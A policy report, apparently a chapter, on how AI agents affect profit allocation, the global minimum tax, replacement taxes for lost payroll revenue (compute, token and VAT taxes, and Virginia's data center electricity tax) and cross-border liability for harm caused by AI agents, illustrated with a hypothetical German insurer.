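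In the EU, real activity can also protect a subsidiary's profit from tax in the parent's country. Germany taxes parent companies on some of the lightly taxed profit of their foreign subsidiaries, and a claims subsidiary that served only its parent would probably fall under that rule. But in 2006, in a case about two Irish subsidiaries of the British confectioner Cadbury Schweppes, the European Court of Justice limited such taxes inside the EU to wholly artificial arrangements. The parent avoids the tax if the subsidiary runs a genuine business, which it can show by having premises, staff and equipment. The insurer would therefore do better to put its claims subsidiary in Dublin than in an island tax haven outside the EU.

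### If agents make the decisions

None of these rules expressly requires a human to make the decisions. But Collier and van Elzelingen (2026), in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules*, argue that the rules depend on decision-makers whom a tax office can identify and place in a country. Starkov, Braukmann and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI Tools on Transfer Pricing and Value Creation*, ask how groups should divide profit when the key functions become "less human". For groups that use AI to make existing work more efficient, they emphasize who controls the risk of the AI investment, since some will fail.

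Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to decide which claims to pay, which to investigate and how much money to set aside for them, and copies of the agent run in Ireland, Finland and Virginia. A tax office can't assign the profit to the place where the decision is made, because that place changes with the computing provider's spare capacity. If it assigns the profit to the country of the server, the insurer can choose that country in a settings menu. Requiring real activity then no longer distinguishes a business from a paper arrangement, because the insurer can have the work actually done wherever tax is low.

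For now, tax offices look for the people who control the agent. Staff at the insurer chose it, set the largest payout it may approve alone and can switch it off. If they are in Cologne, control is there too, wherever the agent runs. This approach works as long as people make the important decisions. It becomes harder if the agents also develop their own successors, because the rules on intangibles reward the work of improving the software, and that work would then have no obvious location either. TaxTalk's *Transfer Pricing in the AI Era* argues for adapting those rules to autonomous systems.

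A more immediate problem is that the test becomes cheap to pass. In 2015 the insurer would have had to move 200 claims handlers and their managers to Dublin to make a convincing case that the work happened there. Now it could move ten supervisors. Ireland taxes large groups at 15 percent, against about 30 percent in Germany, so booking the 10 million euros in Dublin would save about 1.5 million a year. The supervisors' payroll is 600,000 euros, which the insurer has to pay anyway. The premises, staff and equipment would all be in Dublin. A German auditor could still object that the supervisors approve whatever the agents propose and that the head office made the decisions worth 10 million euros. The auditor would need to show how the supervisors spend their days, which is hard to do from another country.

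The usual reply is that AI work is more tied to physical places than it looks because it needs data centers. These cost billions, are easy to see, and may wait years for a connection to the grid. Singapore stopped approving new ones between 2019 and 2022 because of the electricity they use. No company could secretly put the chips for a large share of the world's AI work on a small island.

This is a good reply to the fear that compute itself will move to tax havens, but it is weaker for a single company, which can rent a little space in an existing data center. The Netherlands, Ireland and Singapore have large data center industries and receive the three largest inflows of shifted profit. Servers also attract little profit beyond a small markup, so the insurer gains more from ten people who can plausibly claim to be in charge than from a data center.

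### The 15 percent minimum tax

The global minimum tax limits what a company gains even if its arrangement passes every test. It applies to groups with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros. If such a group pays less than 15 percent on its profit in some country, governments collect the difference as a top-up tax. The country where the group books the profit can collect it first. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, the other countries where the group operates can. For a large German insurer with the zero-tax subsidiary described above, Germany would collect about 1.5 million euros on the 10 million, even if its other rules failed to tax that profit. The arrangement would then save 1.5 million instead of 3 million.

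Clifford, Miethe and Semelet used German tax records with complete coverage of havens and found that shifted profit rises exponentially with the size of the corporate group. A tax on large groups is therefore reasonably well targeted.

Before the top-up tax applies, a group subtracts from its profit a percentage of its payroll and of the book value of its tangible assets in the country. Under the OECD's model rules, the 2026 rates are 9.4 percent of payroll and 7.4 percent of tangible assets, and both fall in steps to 5 percent by 2033. *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives* (2026) explains that the tax should fall on profit that companies shift through intangibles and should spare a routine return on real activity.

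A hypothetical subsidiary in a country without corporate tax has a profit of 100, a payroll of 50 and tangible assets of 200. It then replaces all its staff with AI agents, which run either on its own new servers, worth 100, or through a cloud service. The example keeps profit at 100 to isolate the effect of the exclusion.

| | Staff | Own servers | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 50 | 0 | 0 |
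| Tangible assets | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Excluded for payroll (9.4 percent) | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Excluded for assets (7.4 percent) | 14.8 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Profit that remains taxable | 80.5 | 77.8 | 85.2 |
| Top-up tax (15 percent) | 12.08 | 11.67 | 12.78 |

The subsidiary lowers its tax by 0.4 by buying servers, even though it has dismissed all its employees. A company can therefore replace people with machines and keep its exclusion, and the minimum tax applies in the same way whether a country gains jobs or servers.

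The advantage doesn't last, because the servers' book value falls. If the subsidiary writes them off evenly over five years, their average book value is 90 in the first year, 70 in the second and 50 in the third. Once the average drops below about 64, the servers exclude less profit than the old payroll did, so from the third year the subsidiary pays slightly more tax than it did with staff, unless it keeps buying new machines.

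If the servers cost 25 a year to write off and run, replacing the payroll of 50 would also raise the subsidiary's profit from 100 to 125. In the first full year, with the servers still counted at 100, it would then owe 15.42 in tax. Most of what a company gains by automating is therefore taxable at the full 15 percent. No one would buy servers just for the exclusion, since 100 of servers lowers the tax by only 1.11 a year. To exclude the entire original profit of 100, the subsidiary would need about 1,150 of servers in addition to its 200 of other assets.

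These rules treat two kinds of renting differently. A company that leases particular machines and controls their use normally records the right to use them as an asset on its balance sheet, and that asset counts toward the exclusion much as an owned server would. A company that buys tokens or ordinary cloud computing has no such asset to count, but the cloud provider can count the servers in its own calculation.

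The assets also have to be in the same country as the subsidiary that claims them, so an island subsidiary can't use servers it owns in Finland to exclude profit on the island. According to *Substance-Based Income Exclusion*, staff and assets count in full if they are in the subsidiary's country more than half the time, and in proportion otherwise. The rule makes sense for aircraft and traveling engineers. A server stays in one place, so it counts in full even if all the work it processes comes from Germany.

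The exclusion alone saves the insurer little. If it moved its ten supervisors to the zero-tax subsidiary, their payroll of 600,000 euros would exclude 56,400 euros of profit from the top-up tax, saving about 8,500 euros. The supervisors matter far more as evidence that the subsidiary runs the business.

### The arrangement for American groups

Most large AI developers are American, and since January 2026 their groups can avoid most of this system. On January 5 the 147 members of the OECD's wider tax group agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement that lets American groups choose to pay no top-up tax to their parent's country or to the other countries where they operate. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the members agreed to this because they consider existing US taxation of domestic and foreign profits strict enough. To qualify, a country must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent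 and a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 percent, among other conditions (Deloitte 2026). At the time of the agreement, only the United States qualified, according to RSM. The EU has confirmed that it will apply the arrangement.

According to Grant Thornton's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*, American groups still owe any top-up tax that a country charges on profit booked there. Ireland and Singapore have such a tax, so a US developer in a large group that signs its European contracts through a subsidiary in either country still pays about 15 percent. If the subsidiary is in a country without one, the developer pays only the US tax on foreign profit, which since 2026 has been 12.6 percent before credits for foreign taxes, with no allowance for tangible assets.

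An American group would therefore owe at most 12.6 on the hypothetical subsidiary's profit of 100, whether the subsidiary has staff, servers or neither. A German group would owe 12.08 if the subsidiary had staff and 15 if it were an empty shell. The arrangement most benefits American groups whose profit has the least real activity behind it. The agreement provides for a later review, partly to check whether competition between groups remains fair.

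The same package lets countries give more generous tax breaks for spending and production without triggering a top-up tax. Mondaq reports that these breaks are capped at 5.5 percent of payroll or of the depreciation of tangible assets, or alternatively at 1 percent of the assets' book value. For servers that cost 100 and last five years, the cap based on depreciation would be 1.1 a year, which is small compared with the other support governments offer data centers.

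The US developer would save only a modest amount of tax by booking the insurer's contract abroad. Its profit of 500,000 euros would bear 105,000 euros of US tax at the ordinary 21 percent rate, compared with 63,000 euros in a zero-tax subsidiary. But the United States taxes much of the profit that its companies earn from foreign customers at about 14 percent if they keep it at home, which comes to 70,000 euros. Moving the profit would then save 7,000 euros a year, before the cost of running a subsidiary and defending its prices. In Ireland, the developer would pay more tax than at home.

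## Replacing payroll tax: taxes on compute, tokens and AI services

The US developer would save about 7,000 euros a year by moving its profit from the insurer's contract to a tax haven. Germany loses about 7 million euros a year in payroll taxes when the insurer replaces 200 claims handlers with AI agents, whether the agents run in Frankfurt or Mumbai.

### What Germany loses with 200 salaries

The handlers earn 60,000 euros a year each, or 12 million euros in total. In 2026 German employers and employees together pay 42.3 percent of such a salary in social contributions, about half each. This consists of 18.6 percent for pensions, 17.5 for health insurance, 3.6 for long-term care and 2.6 for unemployment insurance. A single person without children also pays roughly 9,500 euros in income tax. The income tax in the table is somewhat too high because it is calculated as if all the handlers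 were single.

| Change in yearly revenue | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Employer's social contributions | −2.5 |
| Employees' social contributions | −2.5 |
| Employees' income tax | −1.9 |
| Tax on the insurer's higher profit | +3.8 |
| Total | −3.2 |

The insurer saves the 10 million euros and its own share of the contributions, so its profit rises by about 12.5 million euros, which Germany taxes at roughly 30 percent. But the profit tax goes to the federal, state and local governments. The pension, health and other insurance funds lose 5.1 million euros and get none of the profit tax directly.

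The lasting loss is smaller if the handlers find other jobs and pay contributions on their new wages. The pension fund will also owe them less in old age if they pay in less now. The short-run loss may be larger, though, because a single handler who can't find work can claim around 23,000 euros a year in unemployment benefit.

Only the profit tax depends much on what the insurer does with the savings. If a claims subsidiary in Dublin keeps them, Germany also loses most of the 3.8 million.

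### How much a tax on wages can raise

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study how tax revenue changes as AI does more of the work. In their model, firms produce output with capital and labor, and labor's share of income is 1 − α. The parameter ε measures how much less people work when the tax on wages rises. If ε is 0.5, a 1 percent cut in the share of wages they keep reduces their work by about 0.5 percent.

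A higher tax rate gives the government a larger part of wages, but it also shrinks output because people work less. The rate that raises the most money is 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). At that rate, labor-tax revenue as a share of output is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5 and labor's share of output is 60 percent, the government can collect at most 46 percent of output by taxing wages. Reaching that maximum would require a tax rate of 77 percent, so real governments collect much less. The maximum falls to 26 percent of output if labor's share falls to 30 percent, and to below 10 percent of output if labor's share falls to 10 percent.

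The formula gives revenue as a share of output. Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI could make output much larger, so labor taxes might still raise more money than they do today. The formula also holds the capital stock fixed, and the model has no borders, so it does not account for firms moving data centers or profits abroad.

As labor's share of income falls, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25 percent consumption tax, for example, is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on both. Even when wages shrink, the owners of AI companies still pay the tax whenever they spend. They roughly estimate that a 37.5 percent consumption tax could raise as much revenue as all US taxes now raise combined.

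### Why the use matters

Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing the compute that firms use in production, at least while people still do most of the consuming. Chips are capital, and companies will build fewer of them if a tax lowers the return. Such a tax can also push a firm into a more wasteful process. Suppose the insurer's agents use 10 euros of compute to settle a claim, and an older process that uses very little compute would cost 11 euros. With a 20 percent compute tax, the agents cost 12 euros, so the insurer goes back to the older process. Each claim now uses an extra euro of resources, and the government collects almost nothing. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this point in 1971.

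A tax on final consumption avoids the problem because the policyholder pays it on her insurance however the insurer settles claims. Korinek and Lockwood therefore support taxes on tokens and digital services only when the buyer is a final consumer. A household would pay the tax on its chatbot subscription but an insurer would pay nothing on its agents, so the tax would not satisfy people who want firms that automate to make up the lost payroll tax.

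There are two reasons to tax AI firms more directly. First, some developers may earn far more than they need to justify their investment, because they have few competitors. Taxing that excess profit wouldn't discourage them from investing, although tax offices find it hard to separate the excess from a reward for risk. Second, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in earlier work that taxing technology that replaces workers can lead companies to develop tools that help workers instead. They expect this to stop working once human labor has lost most of its value.

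Korinek and Lockwood see a larger role for compute taxes in a more distant future when AI systems own most capital and spend much of what they earn on their own purposes. A consumption tax on people would then miss most of the economy. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent.

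A simpler reason not to expect much from a tax on AI services is that its base is much smaller than that of a payroll tax. The insurer spends only a sixth as much on agents as it did on wages, so replacing the 5.1 million euros of lost contributions would take a tax of about 250 percent. If Germany charged that rate only on agents running on German servers, the insurer would save 5.1 million euros a year by moving them abroad, many times the cost of moving in any of the earlier examples. Most of the replacement revenue would have to come from taxing the insurer's savings, either as profit or, if it lowers its premiums, when policyholders spend the difference.

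### Taxing the chips or taxing the customer

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several taxes that could make up for lost payroll revenue or pay for the harm that AI causes. Faivre and Cen consider extending payroll tax to AI, since it pays for the programs that displaced workers need, but an AI agent has no wage to tax. A tax on data centers is easier to measure, but companies could move their computing to another state or country. Faivre and Cen suggest that governments could limit this by adopting similar taxes together. Without such coordination, they see a case for taxing the use of AI services, because consumption is harder to move.

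| Tax | What the government taxes | Connecting factor | Leakage | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chips, or computing time | Server | High: firms can rent chips abroad | Moderate: there are few large sites, but chips lose value fast |
| Data center electricity tax | Kilowatt-hours | Server | Low for existing sites, higher for new ones | Easy: utilities already meter the power |
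| Token tax | Tokens sold, or their price | Customer, if the law is written that way | In-house models, and AI hidden inside other services | Hard per token, easier as a share of the price |
| Digital services tax | Revenue from certain online services | User | Low, but other countries may retaliate | Fairly easy: few large firms pay |
| Value-added tax (VAT) | Price of most goods and services | Customer | Low, except for in-house use by exempt firms | Easy: the system already exists |

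Any of these taxes could be written differently. For instance, a law could tax the compute that German firms use anywhere in the world, and the insurer would then gain nothing by moving its agents. But German tax authorities would need to know how much compute the agents use in Mumbai, and the provider there might not report it.

### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, now taxes the electricity they use. Faivre and Cen describe this as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data center electricity. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. The tax applies to electricity that operators generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by building their own power plants. Because it covers all data centers,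 the state doesn't have to decide which servers do AI work.

Virginia can keep at most $600 million a year from the tax for its general budget. The state will refund anything above that to the operators in proportion to what they paid. Revenue reaches the cap when data centers use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of 6.2 gigawatts. Beyond that point, new data centers bring the state no additional revenue from this tax, and the net rate falls for all operators.

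Virginia expected to collect about $100 million from the tax in the first two months but collected about $26 million, according to Scott (2026), *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*. Revenue in October alone was $66.5 million, and the total for four months was $91.4 million, according to Schmidt (2026), *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*. The state still expects $600 million by the end of June, which would require about $64 million a month from November on. October's figure makes that plausible, though it may include late payments for earlier months.

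The tax gives companies little reason to leave. The tax on a data center that draws 100 megawatts all year is $9.6 million, but building one and filling it with AI chips costs billions. If the insurer's agents use 750,000 kilowatt-hours a year (an invented figure), the tax is about $8,000, less than half a percent of what the insurer pays for the agents.

Virginia has also kept its sales tax exemption for servers and other data center equipment, which is worth much more to the companies than the tax takes from them. Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed ending the exemption outright. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* reports a concern that changing it before 2035 could hurt the state's reputation for stable investment. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, calculates that the $600 million is less than a third of the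 reported benefit from the exemption. The comparison is rough because companies report the benefit themselves and it varies from year to year.

The result looks like a compromise between an industry that can relocate and voters who want it to pay more. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* describes how state Senate Democrats bet they had the leverage and public support to demand more money, and suggests that other states may follow. Virginia can tax the data centers it already has because they are hard to move, but it still subsidizes equipment that companies have yet to buy.

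Ohio requires large data centers to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Faivre and Cen present this as protection for other customers, who might otherwise pay for power lines that no one needs. The rule also discourages data centers from leaving, because an operator that shifts its AI work abroad still owes most of the bill.

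Other American proposals would tax companies rather than servers. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give a public wealth fund a share of large AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes data centers' energy use into account. A stock tax would be hard to escape by moving servers, but new AI companies might incorporate abroad if they expected the government to repeat it.

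### VAT on agents from abroad

Germany already taxes AI services regardless of where the server is. When a household in Leipzig subscribes to a chatbot, the foreign seller must charge 19 percent German VAT. When a German company buys AI services from abroad, it calculates and reports the VAT itself. A car parts maker then subtracts the same amount from the VAT it owes on its sales, so the tax costs it nothing. This is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend, since only final consumers bear the tax.

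Insurers are an exception because insurance is generally exempt from VAT. The insurer doesn't charge VAT on its policies and can't reclaim the VAT it pays on its purchases. It owes 380,000 euros of German VAT on the 2 million euros it pays for agents, and it would owe the same if the agents ran in Mumbai or if the developer signed the contract through an Irish subsidiary.

The insurer paid no VAT on its claims handlers' wages, so VAT slightly favors people over purchased agents. It also favors running an open-weight model in-house. Suppose this also cost the insurer 2 million euros a year, with 600,000 for rented machines and 1.4 million for its own engineers.

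| How the insurer settles claims | Cost before VAT (euros) | VAT it can't reclaim (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers | 12,000,000 | 0 |
| Agents bought from the developer | 2,000,000 | 380,000 |
| Open-weight model run in-house | 2,000,000 | 114,000 |

The insurer saves 266,000 euros a year in VAT by running its own model. If its engineers work in Germany, the government recovers some of this through income tax and social contributions on their pay. With fewer engineers, or with engineers abroad, it would recover less. Banks and most health care providers are also largely exempt from VAT, so they have the same reason to avoid buying AI services.

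The insurer might also try to buy the agents through a branch outside the EU. A company and its branch normally count as one taxpayer, so services between them are not subject to VAT. The European Court of Justice limited this rule in 2014 in a case about the insurance group Skandia, whose American company bought computer services and passed them on to its Swedish branch. The branch belonged to a group of companies that Sweden treated as a single VAT payer, and the court ruled that this membership made the services taxable. If the insurer's head office belonged to no such group, the German tax office could still argue that Cologne was the real customer and the foreign branch only paid the bill.

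The policyholder also pays insurance tax on her premium, at 19 percent for most property and car policies. Germany taxes policies that cover risks in Germany, a location rule similar to that of VAT. Raising this tax would be one way to collect more from insurance after automation, but people whose insurers still employ claims handlers would also pay more.

### Objections

A token is a poor unit to tax because different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and their prices vary widely. A tax of $1 per million output tokens would add 4 percent to the $25 price of Claude Opus 5 but double the price of a simple model that sells for $1. The government could tax the price instead, as VAT does, but it would still have to decide how much of a travel agency's fee, for example, is for AI. Faivre and Cen suggest that governments might go by firms' marketing, so that a firm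 that advertises an AI product pays the AI tax. Companies could respond by advertising AI less, and their customers wouldn't notice any difference in the product.

In-house use is harder to tax. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on access to outside models could encourage companies to develop AI internally. They suggest also taxing data centers, or keeping the access tax low enough that ordinary firms won't do so. But the two taxes together work only within one country. If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own servers in Mumbai, it buys no AI service and uses no data center in Germany, so it pays neither tax. Germany could require resident companies to declare the AI work they do for themselves abroad and tax its cost. Auditors could check this more easily than where each claim is processed, because the insurer's accounts in Cologne would show what it spends on the servers.

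Digital services taxes have also led to trade disputes. In 2019 France introduced a 3 percent tax on large companies' revenue from services such as online advertising and marketplaces, counting only revenue linked to users in France. Britain followed with a 2 percent tax in 2020. Most of the companies that pay are American. The United States threatened France with tariffs, and Canada withdrew its own tax in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it. These taxes mostly don't cover the sale of AI agents to businesses, so a government that wanted to tax the insurer's developer would have to extend them and risk another dispute.

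VAT is easier to defend because domestic and foreign sellers charge the same rate. That may not prevent retaliation, since in 2025 the Trump administration counted VAT among the foreign practices that could justify American tariffs. But European governments rely so heavily on VAT that they are much less likely to give it up than a small tax on online advertising.

Even a tax that companies can't avoid may fall on the wrong people. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may pass an AI tax on to small businesses and poorer users, and that large AI companies can lobby for exemptions that smaller competitors don't get. An insurer whose competitors pay the same tax could add its 380,000 euros of VAT to premiums. This weakens the case for a special AI tax more than the case for VAT, which is meant to fall on consumers.

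### Customs duties on digital imports

Since March 2026, countries have had more freedom to tax AI services at the border. World Trade Organization (WTO) members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing the ban until this year, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). The ban, which covered software and audiovisual content, among other things, expired on March 30, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

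The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to extend the ban on e-commerce tariffs until the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to disagreement over how long the extension should last.

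Some countries are going ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce, concluded in 2024, that bans these duties among its members (Digital Watch, *WTO Ministerial*). At a meeting in October, the United States criticized the head of the WTO for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the EU defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). The meeting produced no decision on the expired ban either (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

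If a country did charge a duty on AI output from abroad, the location of the server would matter again, and companies would have a reason to bring their AI work into the country. Suppose the German insurer were Brazilian, and Brazil charged 10 percent on foreign AI services. The insurer would owe 200,000 euros a year if its agents ran in Virginia and nothing if they ran in São Paulo. Combined with a tax on local data centers, the duty would remove much of the reason that tax gives companies to move abroad.

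The duty would be difficult to collect. Customs officers can't inspect tokens, so Brazil would probably have to collect it from the customer, as Germany does with VAT. It would also have to know where the tokens were generated. Under Anthropic's "global" setting, one claim might count as an import and the next might not, and only the provider would have the records to tell which.

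## Liability for harm caused from another country

Suppose the insurer's AI agents run in Mumbai and make two mistakes. They refuse to pay a policyholder in Leipzig for her flooded kitchen, although her policy covers it, and they leak the medical files of 10,000 people with health policies. If courts award each of those people 500 euros, the damages total 5 million euros (all figures are invented).

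To get any money, victims need a court that will hear their case, a law that entitles them to compensation, someone to sue and a way to collect. Running the AI agents in Mumbai instead of Frankfurt seldom changes which court hears the case or which law applies. Collecting is harder if the supplier is abroad and has little money, wherever its servers are.

### Which court hears the case

The German Insurance Contract Act lets the woman in Leipzig, as a policyholder, sue the insurer where she lives, and the insurer can't remove that right in its standard terms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets the people whose files leaked sue in the EU country where they live.

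The US developer has no contract with any of them, so they would generally have to sue it in tort, the law of wrongs outside a contract. EU rules allow such a suit where the harmful event occurred. In 1976 the European Court of Justice held that a Dutch plant nursery could sue a French potash mine, whose salt discharges had polluted the Rhine, in either the country where the mine had acted or the one where the damage occurred. German procedural law gives victims the same choice against companies from outside the EU.

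In 2012, the court ruled that an online advertiser acts at its seat, because the location of the server is too uncertain. The case concerned a German company that had used the trademark of the Austrian firm Wintersteiger as a keyword for advertisements on Google's German site. By this reasoning, a developer that runs agents on servers in Mumbai and manages them from California acts in California.

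It is harder to determine where a purely financial loss occurred. The court held in 2016 that a claimant can't sue in a country merely because the loss appeared in a bank account there. The woman in Leipzig might therefore have to sue the developer in the United States, but she doesn't need to while the insurer can pay.

Before hearing a suit against an outside company, American courts ask whether it deliberately served their state's market. In 2021 the Supreme Court let accident victims in Montana and Minnesota sue Ford in their own states, although Ford had first sold the cars in other states. In 2011 it stopped a New Jersey worker from suing a British manufacturer there over a machine that injured his hand. The manufacturer had sold through an independent American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. A foreign AI vendor might avoid suits in some state courts by selling through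 a reseller. The location of its servers wouldn't help it much, since both cases depended on how the company sold its products.

### Whose law applies

For most torts, a German court must follow the EU's Rome II Regulation and apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the event that caused it took place. Suppose an AI agent running on a server in Mumbai tells a woman in Leipzig that she can safely switch her power back on, and the wet wiring starts a fire. German law applies to the damage to her house. Rome II makes exceptions if both parties live in the same country or if the case has a much closer connection to another country, but the server's location would hardly be enough to establish such a connection.

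Rome II doesn't cover violations of privacy. If the GDPR doesn't settle a question about the leaked files, a German court would use an older national rule, which starts from the law of the place where the wrongdoer acted. The vendor could then argue for Indian law. The victims can prevent this if they choose the law of the place where the harm occurred early in the lawsuit.

Most American states decide which law applies by weighing several connections, including the place of the injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the center of their relationship. For an American counterpart of the insurer with policyholders in Ohio, moving the server could change only the place of the conduct. Some states apply the law of the place of the injury.

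Companies can change the applicable law much more easily with a contract clause, at least between themselves. German courts review standard contract terms even between businesses, and often strike down terms that cap liability for a breach of core duties. Some German companies choose Swiss law to avoid this review. If the developer and the insurer chose a law that upholds such caps and limited liability to one year's fees, the insurer could recover only 2 million of the 5 million euros that the leak cost. This is regulatory arbitrage by Riles's test, even though no one has to move a server.

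These clauses don't bind the policyholders. EU rules leave an insurer little freedom to choose a foreign law for an ordinary household policy. Parties can agree in advance on which law will govern torts between them only if all of them are in business and negotiate freely, and their agreement can't reduce anyone else's rights.

### Whom the victims can sue

The policyholders can't sue the agent because it is not a legal person. The obvious defendant for the woman with the flooded kitchen is her insurer. It owes her the money under her policy, plus interest for late payment, and it can't excuse itself by blaming the software. The next section covers companies run by AI systems, which raise a further difficulty.

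The woman is less certain to recover losses beyond the claim. If she spends a month in a hotel because she can't afford repairs, the insurer owes her the hotel bill only if it was at fault. German law presumes fault but lets the insurer try to disprove it. If a supervisor carelessly approved the refusal, the insurer is responsible for the mistake. If no human looked at the claim, the insurer could argue that it had picked a reputable developer and tested the agents properly. Lawyers disagree about whether a company is responsible for its software's mistakes as it is for those of staff and contractors. If it isn't, the insurer would strengthen its defense by removing its supervisors.

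The victims of the leak can claim full compensation from the insurer. Under the GDPR, when several companies are involved in a breach, each one responsible for it is liable for the whole damage. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was not responsible in any way. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the European Court of Justice ruled that the organization holding the data must prove its security was appropriate, and that fear of future misuse can count as damage.

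So the victims do not have to find out who built the agents or where they ran, though the insurer would have to if it wanted to pass the cost on to its supplier.

### A vendor with nothing to lose

Suppose the insurer had bought the agents from a small vendor abroad instead of from the US developer. The vendor runs an open-weight model on rented machines and has assets worth 100,000 euros. A court orders it to pay 5 million euros for the leak, but it pays only 100,000 and closes.

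The legal economist Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A firm with assets A that may cause harm H can never pay more than the smaller of the two. When it decides how careful to be, it therefore weighs the cost of a precaution against

p × min(H, A)

where p is the probability of the harm. If A is smaller than H, the firm ignores part of the harm that it might cause.

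Suppose security tests cost 60,000 euros a year and cut the yearly probability of a 5 million euro leak from 4 percent to 1 percent. They prevent 150,000 euros of expected harm a year, so they are worth doing.

| Vendor's assets (euros) | Expected payment without tests | Expected payment with tests | Vendor's gain from testing, before the 60,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
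| 2 million | 80,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 million or more | 200,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |

The small vendor skips the tests because they cost more than the 3,000 euros it would be willing to pay. They would be worth buying only for a vendor with assets of at least 2 million euros.

The table assumes strict liability, under which the vendor pays whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule that frees the vendor from liability if it tests, testing saves it the entire expected payment and pays off once it has 1.5 million euros in assets. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can lead firms to take care with fewer assets than they would need under strict liability. The vendor with 100,000 euros still has no financial reason to test, because testing would cost it 60,000 euros and save it an expected payment of 4,000.

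A careful competitor with enough assets to cover its liability spends 60,000 euros on tests and expects to pay 50,000 in damages, for a total of 110,000. The small vendor's total is 4,000 euros, so it can charge 106,000 euros less, which is over 5 percent of a 2 million euro contract.

Germany has a type of limited company that needs only one euro of capital, so the vendor doesn't have to go abroad for this. But registering abroad makes it harder for creditors to pursue the owners. The law of the company's home country usually decides when shareholders are personally liable, and a liquidator there may have little interest in recovering money that the owners took out before the leak.

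Many small firms are careful anyway, because they would also lose their future business if they went bankrupt. In Shavell's formula, A should include the value of that business. A vendor that has spent years developing its own model would lose a lot, but one that sells access to an open-weight model may be able to start again a month later under another name, with the same files.

The insurer is a solvent company standing between the vendor and the victims, so it would have to cover the 4.9 million euros that the vendor can't pay. That makes the tests worth 147,000 euros a year to the insurer, which would benefit from paying for them itself or requiring a guarantee from a richer company. The judgment-proof problem is worse when people buy directly from the vendor, such as when a family pays a foreign company for an agent that gives medical advice.

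Governments can also require vendors to carry liability insurance. A fair premium for 5 million euros of cover would be about 50,000 euros a year if the vendor tested its agents and 200,000 if it didn't. The vendor would then spend 60,000 euros on tests to save 150,000 on premiums, if its insurer could check whether it had run them.

Oil tankers are a precedent. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, spilled its cargo off Cornwall, and the British government struggled to make its owner pay. It obtained a settlement after its lawyers had a sister ship arrested in Singapore. In 1969, governments agreed on a convention that requires larger tankers to carry pollution insurance. Member states must make sure that tankers using their ports have it, wherever they are registered. A country could similarly ask foreign AI vendors for proof of insurance before they sell to its residents.

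### Collecting from a defendant abroad

A court can seize only assets in its own country, even if the defendant has money elsewhere. This limit matters little within the EU, where a German judgment, for example, is enforceable in Ireland without a separate court procedure. A developer that signs its European contracts through an Irish subsidiary is therefore easier to collect from than one that signs them through a Delaware company.

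The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to do something similar worldwide. It took effect between the EU and Ukraine in September 2023, and Uruguay and the United Kingdom have since joined. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and India is not a member.

The convention would not help much with harm from AI agents even if every country joined. It excludes privacy, so a judgment over the leaked files doesn't qualify. For other torts, it covers only physical harm to people or property, and the act that directly caused the harm must have occurred in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a vendor in London ran the agent that caused the fire in Leipzig, it could argue that it did nothing in Germany. A British court might locate the act in London or at the server in Mumbai, and in either case the provision would not cover the German judgment.

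Outside the convention, each country decides for itself whether to enforce foreign judgments. Most American states enforce foreign money judgments under similar statutes if the foreign court had jurisdiction by American standards and the procedure was fair. India directly enforces judgments from a list of countries that includes Britain and Singapore but not Germany. Someone who wins in a German court has to file a new lawsuit in India based on the judgment.

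Workers at a Texas factory fell ill after handling asbestos mined by Cape, a British group. Cape did not take part in the later lawsuits, and a Texas court awarded the workers more than $15 million. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award because Cape itself had not been present in the United States. Cape had sold the asbestos through separate companies, and the court accepted that a group may use its structure to place future liabilities on one of its members. A group that sells AI agents could divide itself in the same way.

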